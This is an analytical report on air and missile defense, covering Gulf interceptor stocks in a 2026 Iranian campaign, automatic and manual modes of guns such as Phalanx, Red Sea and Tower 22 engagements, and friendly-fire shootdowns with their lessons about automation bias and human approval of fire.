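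Qatar is estimated to have used about 40% of its Patriot interceptors, the UAE and Kuwait 75%, and Bahrain 87%. These estimates depend heavily on how many interceptors the crews fired at each target. Bahrain claimed to have shot down 106 ballistic missiles by 11 March, which would have taken 106 Patriots at one per missile or 212 at two. American batteries may have fired some of those Patriots.

Crews seldom fired Patriot interceptors at drones, so ballistic missile attacks probably caused most of the depletion in Patriot stocks. Cheaper drone defenses would have freed fighters and saved air-to-air missiles, but they would have saved few Patriot interceptors.

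### Attacks on the launchers

Meanwhile, the United States and Israel were trying to destroy Iran's weapons before Iran could launch them. By Park's account, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and Israel struck more than 750. After the tenth day, the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Those targets included much more than missile and drone sites.

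Iran's launches fell quickly. The UAE's first count was 137 ballistic missiles and 209 drones. The number of missiles dropped first. On 4 March the UAE reported only three, 98% fewer than in the first count, but still 129 drones. On 9 March it detected 15 missiles and 18 drones, down 89% and 91% from the first count.

The UAE's drone figures allow a rough comparison of what interception and the fall in launches each achieved:

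| Situation | Drones that fell in the UAE |
|---|---|
| First count, if the UAE had stopped none | 209 |
| First count, with interception | 14 |
| 9 March, if the UAE had stopped none | 18 |
| 9 March, with interception | 1 |

On these figures, interception and the drop in launches each cut the number of drones getting through by more than 90%, and together they cut it by more than 99%. A drop in launches therefore helps a great deal even when the defender already stops 19 drones in 20.

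But attacks on launchers caused only part of the drop. Israel's military said it had disabled 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by the 16th day. If the remaining 30% had kept firing at the original rate, the UAE would have faced about 41 missiles a day. It already faced far fewer a week earlier, so the surviving launchers must have been firing less often. Park suggests that the loss of Iran's leaders had disrupted its command, and that Iran was saving missiles and protecting its launchers. The strikes may therefore have also reduced firing indirectly, by making launcher crews hide.

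The 70% figure also does not cover drones, which do not need ballistic missile launchers. Iran kept enough in reserve to increase its fire again. Janes reports that the UAE engaged 20 ballistic missiles on 28 March, more than on 9 March.

Strikes on launch sites can cost less than interception once the side carrying them out controls the sky. American aircraft began the war with long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each, but switched to guided bombs costing under $100,000 as Iran's air defenses weakened. At one bomb per target, the bombs for 500 targets a day would cost at most $50 million, about the price of 12 to 16 Patriots. Aircraft, fuel and crews would add to that. Ukraine also attacks launch sites, but without air superiority.

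### What Ukrainian specialists could change

The Gulf states asked Ukraine for help in the first week. According to Harding, the first Ukrainian advisers arrived on 3 March, along with British military personnel. Harding expected interceptor drones such as the Sting to follow soon.

The UAE's interception rate rose just after that date, from 92% to between 96 and 97%. The timing is weak evidence that the advisers caused the increase. They could have given useful advice within days on where to place guns or when to save missiles, but training local interceptor pilots takes weeks. Fighter jets, British help and the crews' own experience could also explain the change.

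Months later, the Gulf's defenses still had the same weakness. In June, Roberts called them "layered in name only" because most of the attention and money went to expensive interceptors. He wanted the defenses to rely mainly on barriers, jammers, guns, helicopters and interceptor drones. That same month, days after the airport strike, the American government approved a $2 billion Kuwaiti order for counter-drone systems. Kuwait would have had less reason to place the order if Ukrainian interceptors had already closed the gap.

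Copying Ukraine's defense takes more than buying Stings. Semafor reports that analysts see linking radars, sensors and command systems as the Gulf's big challenge.

### Smaller attacks after the spring

Iran's later attacks were far smaller. In June, Kuwait engaged 24 drones in one attack (Vasundharadevi, *Kuwait engages 24 Iranian drones in latest attack*). In the capacity model, one person could approve firing on that many slow drones even if they all arrived together. A July attack consisted of two ballistic missiles and 13 drones (Pavithran, *US-Iran strikes*).

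The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June that gave them 60 days to settle the details of an interim peace deal, but Iran attacked Bahrain and Kuwait again on 28 June after American air strikes, according to JC Post's *Iran attacks Gulf states hosting US military, threatens ceasefire talks* (2026). There was a lull in attacks on Bahrain from early September until 13 November. Eight days later, an attack set fire to an industrial site there and injured two people, one critically, according to Daily Sabah's *Bahrain industrial site, US positions targeted by fresh Iran strikes*.

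By early December the attacks had also spread south. On 1 December, Saudi Arabia shot down six drones over its Eastern Province and two cruise missiles that Yemen's Houthis had fired toward Riyadh, according to Shafaq News' *Saudi-led coalition reports Riyadh-bound missile interceptions* (2026). The next day, Saudi Arabia reported shooting down more Houthi drones, Qatar condemned new Iranian attacks on Kuwait, and President Trump said that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement with Iran, according to Gulf News' *Hormuz tanker attacked, Saudi Arabia intercepts drones*.

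## Ships and bases with seconds to respond

The case for letting a weapon fire without human approval is strongest when the target first appears close by. Some crews in Kuwait had as little as 45 seconds to stop an Iranian drone, and a warship's last-defense gun may have less than ten seconds to stop a missile. American ships have carried an automatic gun for this purpose since 1980, so there is a long record of how crews use one.

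### How the Phalanx fires by itself

The Phalanx is a six-barreled 20 mm gun with its own search and tracking radars. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the gun can search for a target, assess whether it is a threat, track it, fire and check whether the target has been destroyed. *Close-In Weapon System Radar*, a Navy training text, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, software does all of this. In manual mode, software does the same work until it shows a "recommend fire" signal, and an operator then fires the gun, which adds the time the operator takes to act.

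The operator uses a panel near the gun or one in the combat information center, where the crew monitors the radar, and can break off an engagement with an override. But a burst may last only two or three seconds, so the operator can prevent a mistake only by noticing it before the gun fires.

The gun also runs out of ammunition quickly. It holds 1,550 rounds and fires 3,000 a minute at small, slow threats such as drones, so it can fire for 31 seconds. At two to three seconds per drone, it can engage 10 to 15 drones.

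The same choice of modes exists for whole ships. On American warships without Aegis, a defense system links the radars, guns, missiles and decoys. It can recommend when to use each weapon or, in automatic mode, fire them by itself.

### Who turns on automatic mode

The officer who chooses the mode must weigh the risk of a missile getting through against the risk of shooting at a friendly aircraft. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi fighter hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's captain said the crew normally kept the Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile (Los Angeles Times, *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*). He said the crew was switching it to automatic when the first missile hit.

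The Stark's crew had known about the aircraft for much longer. According to an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, an American radar plane warned the ship when the fighter was about 200 nautical miles away, and the ship's own radar found it 11 minutes before the first hit. The fighter turned toward the ship four minutes before the hit. The account argues that the tactical action officer, who ran the combat information center, should have put the gun on automatic then. He put it on standby about a minute before the hit.

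Automatic mode might not have saved the ship, because the missiles may have approached along the edge of an area the gun could not cover. Still, a gun that reacts within seconds is of little use if the crew takes minutes to turn it on. The captain's caution was reasonable, because ships still shoot down friendly aircraft, as the cruiser USS Gettysburg did in December 2024 when it hit a US Navy jet.

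On land, the US Army uses a version of the Phalanx against rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) describes how the system detects an incoming round, a human operator certifies the target, an alarm sounds so people can take cover, and the gun fires hundreds of rounds that explode at a set height to reduce injuries below. A presentation by Raytheon, the manufacturer, also lists autonomous operation as an option for the land version, so the Army chose to keep a person in the process even though soldiers have only seconds to take cover.

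The land version shot down one of five rockets fired at Kabul airport in August 2021, Defense Daily reports. Three landed outside the airfield and one inside, without hurting anyone. The system predicts where a round will land, so it may not have fired at the three that were going to miss. If so, it stopped one of the two rockets headed for the airfield.

### The missile that came within a mile

At about 11:30 p.m. on 30 January 2024, the Houthis fired one anti-ship cruise missile from Yemen toward the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024) announced that the USS Gravely had shot it down, but did not say how close it had come. CNN reported that the destroyer had used its Phalanx gun when the missile was within a mile. Lendon's *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* quotes Carl Schuster, a former US Navy captain, who estimated that the missile was flying at about 600 mph (965 km/h)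 and was four seconds from impact when a burst of two to three seconds destroyed it.

On those figures, the gun started firing when the missile was six or seven seconds away. Nobody could have spent 15 seconds approving that shot. But an operator already watching for the "recommend fire" signal could have reacted in about a second, so the timing does not prove that the gun was in automatic mode. The official who confirmed the incident to Navy Times (2024) would not explain why the ship had needed the gun.

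Waiting until the last mile is dangerous even when the gun hits the missile. Schuster said large pieces of a destroyed missile can fly up to 500 m and pierce unarmored parts of a ship from about 200 m away. He thought that about 2% of the debris from a missile like this one might reach the ship.

American destroyers had stopped earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more. The table shows how long different weapons take to cover eight miles and one mile. The speeds for the two drones come from the Ukrainian campaign, and the ballistic missile's speed is the one American officers gave for Houthi weapons.

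| Weapon | Speed | Time to cover 8 miles | Time to cover 1 mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type drone | 180 km/h | 257 s | 32 s |
| Jet-powered drone | 400 km/h | 116 s | 14 s |
| Cruise missile, as at the Gravely | 965 km/h | 48 s | 6 s |
| Anti-ship ballistic missile | about 4,800 km/h | 10 s | 1 s |

Against a slow drone, a person has time to approve a shot even in the last mile. Against a cruise missile, the person needs to decide several miles out, which depends on when the ship detects it. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, told Navy Times that the missile may have flown low over the water, where radar sees it late because of the curve of the Earth. The standard formula for how far a radar can see is

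distance = 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

with the distance in kilometers and the heights in meters. A radar 20 m above the water can see a missile flying at 5 m from about 28 km. At 965 km/h, the missile takes 103 seconds to cover that distance. At twice the speed of sound it takes about 40.

If the Gravely's radar picked up the missile at the horizon, the crew had more than a minute and a half to respond. Something went wrong during that time. Perhaps the missile was detected late, or another weapon missed it. *Close-in Weapons Systems*, a Navy article (Kunstmann, 2025), describes guns like the Phalanx as built to respond automatically, faster than people can react. That is right for the last mile, but most attacks on American ships in the Red Sea ended much farther out.

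### Red Sea crews with more time

American destroyers and aircraft shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles between October 2023 and the end of January 2024, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. The Gravely's engagement was the first of these reported to involve a Phalanx.

In one of the largest fights, on 19 October 2023, the USS Carney shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles in 10 hours, according to the U.S. Navy, an average of one target every 32 minutes. That December, the Carney shot down 14 drones in one engagement. Even if all 14 had arrived together, one person taking 15 seconds per drone could have approved the shots in three and a half minutes, less time than a slow drone takes to fly eight miles.

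Ballistic missiles left much less time, but officers still described the decision to fire as a human one. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of American forces in the Middle East, told 60 Minutes that a destroyer's captain has about 9 to 15 seconds to decide whether to shoot one down (transcribed in Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks*). Commander Justin Smith of the USS Mason gave the same range and said his crew could see a missile one to two minutes before it arrived. The Carney's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, gave a range of 9 to 20 seconds "from start to finish" in Stancy's *Inside the USS Carney’s harrowing and unprecedented deployment*.

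Captains could decide this fast partly because they had made some choices beforehand. Robertson said his crew followed planned responses and that he needed full confidence in the tactical action officers and the rest of the watch. Neither captain said whether he ever let Aegis fire by itself under preset rules.

The fighting in the Red Sea was a weaker test of defense against large salvos. Navy Times noted after the Gravely's engagement that American interceptions had mostly involved one or two targets at a time, and van Tol said it remained to be seen how crews would cope with more complex attacks. If five ballistic missiles arrived together and a captain took nine seconds to decide on each, the fifth decision would come after 45 seconds, probably too late. The captain could avoid this delay by giving one order covering all five.

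The missiles were also expensive. By February 2024 the Navy had fired about 100 Standard missiles, its main ship-launched interceptors, at up to $4 million each. Some of the Houthi drones they destroyed may have cost $10,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, so a missile could cost up to 400 times as much as its target. Smith said he could not put a price on his sailors' safety.

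### Four minutes at Tower 22

Two days before the Gravely's engagement, a single drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq. It killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people.

Flying's *Report Cites Drone Mix-Up in Attack That Killed 3 Soldiers* gave the first explanation, that the defenders might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one. In February 2024, The Spokesman-Review reported a preliminary finding that the drone had flown too low for the defenses to detect it. An airman who had served at the base the year before told The Intercept (2024) that one of the radars there had been broken 80% of the time.

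The Army's full investigation, which The Washington Post (2025) obtained, shows that the base did detect something. About 90 minutes before the attack, an intelligence report warned that militias were discussing plans to target American forces. At 5:30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American surveillance drone come in to land. A minute later, the screen showed an unknown object approaching from the south. Nobody assessed it as a threat or ordered people to take cover, and at 5:35 the attack drone exploded in the living quarters.

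Crew members told investigators that they had not seen a drone on their screens. They recalled two objects that they had taken for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The radars could not classify what they detected, and the camera that might have identified the object was pointing at the friendly drone. The investigation also blamed exhaustion, poor training and confusion about responsibilities. An enlisted leader rather than an officer was in charge, and the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions."

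Identification therefore failed, and so did command. Approval to fire never became an issue, because the base had no weapon that could shoot a drone down, only electronic defenses that could disrupt one. Four months earlier, the Army's regional headquarters had refused the base an air-defense system because the only one available was needed for training in the United States. It had also refused a better radar.

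An automatic gun might have stopped the drone, but the crew would still have had to identify it. A gun that fired at every unknown object could also have hit the American drone that was landing, and if the crew had switched it off for the landing, it would have been off when the attacker arrived. If the crew had assessed the drone correctly, they could have saved lives without any gun, because four minutes is enough time to wake people and get many of them into bunkers. Afterward the Army cut night shifts from 12 hours to eight, sent more leaders and added training.

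### Two missiles and a 45-minute reload

The American garrison at Al Tanf in Syria, 13 miles from Tower 22, did have a weapon that could shoot down drones. Americans interviewed by the Foreign Policy Research Institute described a launcher there that held two Coyote interceptors. Because one was not reliable enough by itself, the operator had to fire both at a single target, and reloading then took about 45 minutes. (The institute's article misdates the Tower 22 attack to April 2024.)

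One launcher could therefore engage one drone every 45 minutes. The militias usually sent only one or two drones at a time, but if a second arrived ten minutes after the first, the launcher could not fire at it, however quickly someone gave permission. Removing a 15-second approval would have shortened the cycle by about half a percent.

To protect friendly aircraft, the launcher also would not work if it detected a friendly transponder within about 10 miles. A slow drone takes more than five minutes to fly that far, so a fighter following one toward the base could block the launcher the whole time. This automatic check could delay the defense far more than a person's decision would. But it protected the fighter's crew, and Al Tanf depended on fighters because drones flew around the base at 100 to 200 feet to avoid the Coyote.

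### Drones launched from trucks

Tower 22's crew had a radar track for four minutes. An attacker can leave even less warning by launching close to the target. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases, one of them in Siberia, more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. It had hidden small quadcopters in wooden cabins on trucks that drivers took near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

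President Zelensky said Ukraine used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and 10 destroyed. Even the lower figure is a heavy loss, because Russia no longer builds some of the bombers involved.

A quadcopter flying at 80 km/h covers 5 km in under four minutes and 2 km in 90 seconds. The drones were less than half as fast as a Shahed, but radars along the border were useless against them because the drones never flew across it. A person at the base could still approve a shot within 90 seconds if a weapon was ready and someone had recognized the attack. Approving shots at many drones would be harder, since one person taking 15 seconds for each could approve only six in that time.

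An automatic gun on the airfield would have helped against those numbers, but only if the base had kept it switched on during an ordinary day, thousands of kilometers from the front, when it might have fired on the base's own aircraft as they took off and landed. The Stark's captain had kept his gun in manual mode to avoid that kind of accident. Searching trucks, sheltering aircraft and covering them with nets would not carry the same risk.

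### One shot at many drones

Weapons that affect many drones at once could reduce the need to choose between having a person approve each shot and letting the machine fire on its own. Recent tests of microwave weapons, which damage or disrupt a drone's electronics, have produced clearer numbers than the US Army's Yuma trials of June 2024.

In April 2025 Britain's defence ministry announced that soldiers had used a radio-frequency weapon to bring down two groups of drones in a single engagement. The weapon had defeated more than 100 drones across all its trials, at an estimated cost of 10 pence a shot. In August 2025 the American company Epirus tested its Leonidas microwave weapon in Indiana and said it disabled all 61 drones it faced, 49 of them with one pulse. Both results come from organizations with an interest in the weapons, and neither trial involved an enemy.

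A person who fires one pulse at 49 drones makes a single decision. Approving each target separately, at 15 seconds each, would have taken over 12 minutes. But the single decision also covers anything else in the beam, including a friendly drone. Deciding where to point the weapon and when to fire is therefore like an officer deciding where and when to use a jammer.

Range is the main limit. The British weapon reaches about 1 km. A Shahed at 180 km/h covers that distance in 20 seconds, and a jet-powered drone at 400 km/h covers it in nine. A person would have to identify the group of drones before it came into range and then fire almost immediately. The weapon would also have to be close to what it protects, so a country the size of Ukraine would need a large number of them.

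A laser has to hold its beam on one drone at a time. Britain said in November 2025 that its DragonFire laser had shot down drones flying at up to 650 km/h in a trial. In early 2026 Lockheed Martin reported that its HELIOS laser had shot down four drones in a test on a Navy ship. These tests show that lasers can shoot down drones, but not that they can stop a saturation attack. A laser can keep firing as long as it has power and cooling, which makes it attractive for destroyers that would otherwise use up their missiles, but rain, fog and dust weaken the beam. If a laser needs five seconds per drone, 50 drones take more than four minutes. If one person approved a target every 15 seconds, the laser would be idle two-thirds of the time, while approving drones in groups would keep it busy.

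### Coordinated swarms in combat

There is little evidence of coordinated swarms in combat, and it concerns small groups, although the drones in these trials are often called swarms. Israel's military said it used a drone swarm to find targets in Gaza in May 2021, but it did not give enough detail to show how far the drones coordinated with each other.

Swarmer, a Ukrainian software company, said in 2025 that Ukrainian units had used its software in combat more than 100 times, usually with one scouting drone and two that dropped bombs. According to the company, people chose the target area, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes among themselves. If that description is accurate, these groups meet Kallenborn's definition of a swarm, because the drones communicated and made a collective decision. But they attacked positions on the ground, and three drones would not saturate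 most air defenses.

Each of the 117 drones that attacked the Russian air bases had a pilot, so they were not a swarm in this sense. A large swarm could be harder to stop if its drones spread out when a microwave weapon fired, because the defender would need several pulses to reach them all. Spreading out would also make group approval less reliable, since ten tracks that a person had approved together might separate and mix with other aircraft before the defense could fire.

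## Friendly aircraft shot down during drone and missile attacks

A crew that approves fire on a single track or a group of tracks may be approving fire on a friendly aircraft. Each such mistake adds to the defender's losses. Human approval is worth some delay if people make this mistake much less often than machines do.

An American Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in December 2024. Official inquiries have examined both incidents. In each, a person decided to fire after equipment had failed to identify the aircraft. Much less is public about a Ukrainian F-16 lost in August 2024 and three American F-15Es shot down over Kuwait in March 2026.

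### What a Patriot does in automatic mode

A Patriot battery's software can classify radar tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile. It uses each track's position, speed, electronic emissions and response to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, the software ranks the threats and an operator fires. In automatic mode, the battery fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless the operator stops it.

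US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default for the Patriot missile system because a ballistic missile leaves an operator very little time. During the invasion of Iraq the next year, Patriots shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three people. In a third incident, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.

In some of the incidents, Kahn and colleagues write, the Patriot was in semi-automatic rather than automatic mode, and a person confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified track. One of the dead was Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, according to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004). The AI Incident Database, which reprints the article, lists his death as a case in which the system misclassified the jet and a person then approved the shot.

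### The Tornado that looked like a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew got no reply to its identification friend or foe (IFF) query, so it fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British inquiry, says the crew had followed its rules of engagement.

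The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet. The inquiry thought the Army should have based the criteria on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The crew had about a minute to decide, enough for four of the 15-second approvals in the capacity model, but had little information to check. The battery's encrypted IFF equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, and the cockpit may not have displayed a warning. The battery had also not loaded the unencrypted code that coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing code as a contributing factor, although the code would not have helped if the whole transponder had lost power.

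The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery had no direct link to headquarters, but people still made the decision to fire.

A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. FlightGlobal describes this crew as newly trained, while the Ministry of Defence calls it fully trained but adds that it had practiced on generic threats rather than on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. Even a very experienced crew would have had to notice a problem with a track that met every criterion.

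### The cruiser that fired on its own carrier's jets

USS Gettysburg carried one of the most modern versions of the Aegis combat system in service, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*. The cruiser directed air defense for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier group. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, after a Houthi drone and cruise missile attack, it fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to land on the carrier. One hit its target after the two crew members had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet. The ship tracked a third jet but did not fire at it.

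The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, describes how the crew lost track of who was in the air. Link 16, the network on which American ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The IFF equipment had been failing for weeks. Observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the ship's system showed the two jets as "unknown" rather than "friendly".

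The people on watch did not know that the IFF equipment was failing, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar plane overhead was having trouble with its own radar. So the crew had poor information about the jets just when the jets were flying toward the carrier, as a Houthi missile would have been.

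Even so, the investigators thought people could have prevented the shots. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025), they found that watch crews across the carrier group had enough information and time but failed to challenge the decision forcefully. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan that night's air strikes. After it fired, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the officer supervising the battle for the group gave no order to cease fire. The investigators said the admiral should have stopped the second shot.

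The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticized the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's short summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion, but doesn't mention the equipment. That omission is misleading, because one Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on correcting Aegis.

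Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He says that the ship's missile system will not fire at an aircraft that returns the right encrypted reply, but that software faults blocked some replies. By his account, one operator got a friendly reply before the radar reduction. Another recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly but did not persist. Eyer wrote this before the Navy released its heavily redacted report. The report broadly supports his description of failing IFF and data links, but public accounts of it do not confirm what he says individual operators did.

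### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

Three American F-15s went down over Kuwait at 7:03 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The first American statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" without naming a weapon. Early reports pointed to surface-to-air missiles, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026).

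A different account appeared within days. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in The EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*, cited an American official as saying that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the F-15Es. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* notes that officials had not publicly confirmed this. The two accounts are compatible because fighters can be part of a country's air defenses.

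Videos support the later account, though nobody has confirmed that they are authentic. One appears to show the F/A-18 close to a burning F-15E, which suggests a short-range, heat-seeking missile fired within sight of the target. In The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026), a former F/A-18 pilot said he could imagine launching one missile by accident, but not three. A ground controller may have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and he may have seen what he expected to see, but the former pilot found even that barely plausible. A heat-seeking missile may also have given the F-15E crews no warning, leaving them little chance to tell the Kuwaitis to stop.

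*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, September 2026) reported that data from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, listed all three F-15Es as losses to friendly fire. The data do not establish why the losses happened, and neither government appears to have published final findings. It is therefore impossible to say whether the cause was time pressure or a failure of IFF, shared data or training.

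If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a pilot fired each missile, and no public account describes software that chose the targets. The losses would then be a poor example of the dangers of AI systems, although an early commentary, New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait*, linked the two.

### An unproven claim about a Ukrainian F-16

Ukraine lost an F-16 and its pilot, Oleksii Mes, on 26 August 2024, during a Russian attack with more than 200 missiles and drones. He had already shot down several targets when controllers lost contact with him. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of Ukraine's parliament, said a Ukrainian Patriot had hit the jet because units had failed to coordinate, but she did not publish evidence. The military confirmed the loss on 29 August without giving a cause and said a commission was investigating.

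President Zelensky dismissed the head of the air force soon afterward, which encouraged speculation, but the dismissal does not establish why the jet was lost. Friendly fire is plausible when many missiles and interceptors are in the air, but the public evidence for it is one politician's statement. Pilot error and a technical fault were also possible. Even if the politician was right, she did not establish whether a person approved the launch or the battery was in automatic mode, so the case is not evidence for or against either way of operating it.

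### Accepting a machine's answer without checking

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. It can lead a person to fail to act because the system gave no alert, or to follow a wrong recommendation. Kahn and colleagues treat the 2003 Patriot incidents as examples of the second error. In a 2005 review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed the Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software as well as human failures. Other critics said the training relied on rote drills rather than judgment. One researcher concluded that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained operators is "de facto a fully automated system".

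This means that a rule requiring human approval can be worth much less than it appears. Let e be the chance that the software labels a friendly aircraft hostile, c the chance that the operator really checks the label, and d the chance that a check reveals the error. The chance of a wrong shot is then

e × (1 − c × d)

Suppose the software mislabels 5% of friendly aircraft. If the operator checks every label and catches nine in ten errors, 0.5% of friendly aircraft are still in danger. If the operator checks only one label in ten, with the same catch rate, 4.55% are in danger, which is close to the 5% expected with no operator approval. Better training and a less hurried routine can raise c, the share of labels checked. But if the operator has only the data that led to the software's error, d, the share of errors caught when checked, is close to zero, and even a diligent operator cannot help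 much.

A low d was at least part of the problem for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The crew saw an incorrect symbol, got no reply from the jet's transponder and had no view of the wider airspace, so calling its decision uncritical is a little unfair. The case that the Gettysburg's crew relied too much on its display is stronger, because other people in the carrier group had information that contradicted it.

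Crews in both cases faced a problem with IFF that has little to do with psychology. A friendly reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile. If 1% of friendly transponders fail, and 100 friendly aircraft pass for every enemy missile, then on average one friendly aircraft will fail to reply for every missile, and half of the silent tracks will be friendly. Speed and height can help tell them apart, but a jet flying toward its base or carrier may look much like an attack. A 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues warned that IFF might malfunction, but told crews to assume a silent contact was an enemy if time was short.

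### When software is right and the crew is wrong

The opposite mistake, in which a crew misreports what its system correctly shows, has killed far more people. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner carrying nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one, and the captain fired. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received intelligence warning of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit the USS Stark the year before.

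The Navy had trained its crews to be skeptical of Aegis and to identify aircraft themselves. Kahn and colleagues contrast this with the Army's preference for automation and conclude that neither approach removes the risk. People who favor more automation can cite the Vincennes as evidence that software may identify some aircraft more reliably than a frightened or exhausted crew. Software does not confuse a rising number with a falling one, and it works as well at the end of a 12-hour shift as at the start.

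The experiment by Kaza and colleagues gives this view some support. According to their model, even their crude software caught slightly more hostile objects than volunteers who had too many objects to label, and it mislabeled slightly fewer harmless ones. But the volunteers probably did worse mainly because they ran out of time. With enough time for each object, people would do much better than the software, according to the model.

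The comparison also assumes that the software has good data, as it did on the Vincennes. At the Patriot battery, the software's criteria were too broad and it received no reply from the Tornado. On the Gettysburg, it did not reliably receive or display the signals that would have shown the jets to be friendly. With the same inputs, more automation in those two cases would probably have led to the same shots sooner.

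### Another approval or better automation

The table shows what each remedy might have changed. The entries are judgments based on public accounts, and the last two rows are mostly blank because the causes are unknown.

| Case | What failed | Another approval | Better automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Transponder, link to headquarters, missile criteria, practice with false alarms | Would help if it came from someone with a wider air picture | Narrower criteria and a warning of transponder failure would help |
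| F/A-18, 2024 | IFF, Link 16, joint training, challenges to the captain's decision | Would help if the carrier had to confirm the target | Working IFF software would probably have prevented the shots |
| Ukrainian F-16, 2024 | Cause not established | Unknown | Unknown |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Not published | Would help only if the approver had correct information | A block on firing at a friendly IFF reply might help |

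Another person watching the same screen would have done little to protect the Tornado. A battalion headquarters with a wider picture might have recognized the jet, and the inquiry thought that a better understanding of the airspace would have made this more likely. The battery's crew had a minute, enough time for a quick call, but the missing equipment meant they had to go through another battery's radio, which also made a useful second opinion harder to get.

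The Gettysburg already had many people who could stop a shot. Eyer explains that the Navy uses "command by negation", which lets a ship's captain act unless a senior officer objects. This is a human version of the veto in supervised autonomous engagement, and it failed in a way that a veto over software can also fail, because the danger developed faster than anyone objected. In the simulated attack missions that Cummings and Mitchell studied, operators had 30 seconds to veto the software's actions. The officer supervising the battle on the night of the Gettysburg's mistake had nearly five minutes, and that was not enough.

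Requiring people aboard the carrier to approve each shot might have worked better than only letting them veto it, since they knew where the carrier's jets were. However, a real missile could arrive while the cruiser waited for approval. Requiring approval only for tracks that could be returning jets would reduce that risk, because the cruiser could fire on everything else without waiting.

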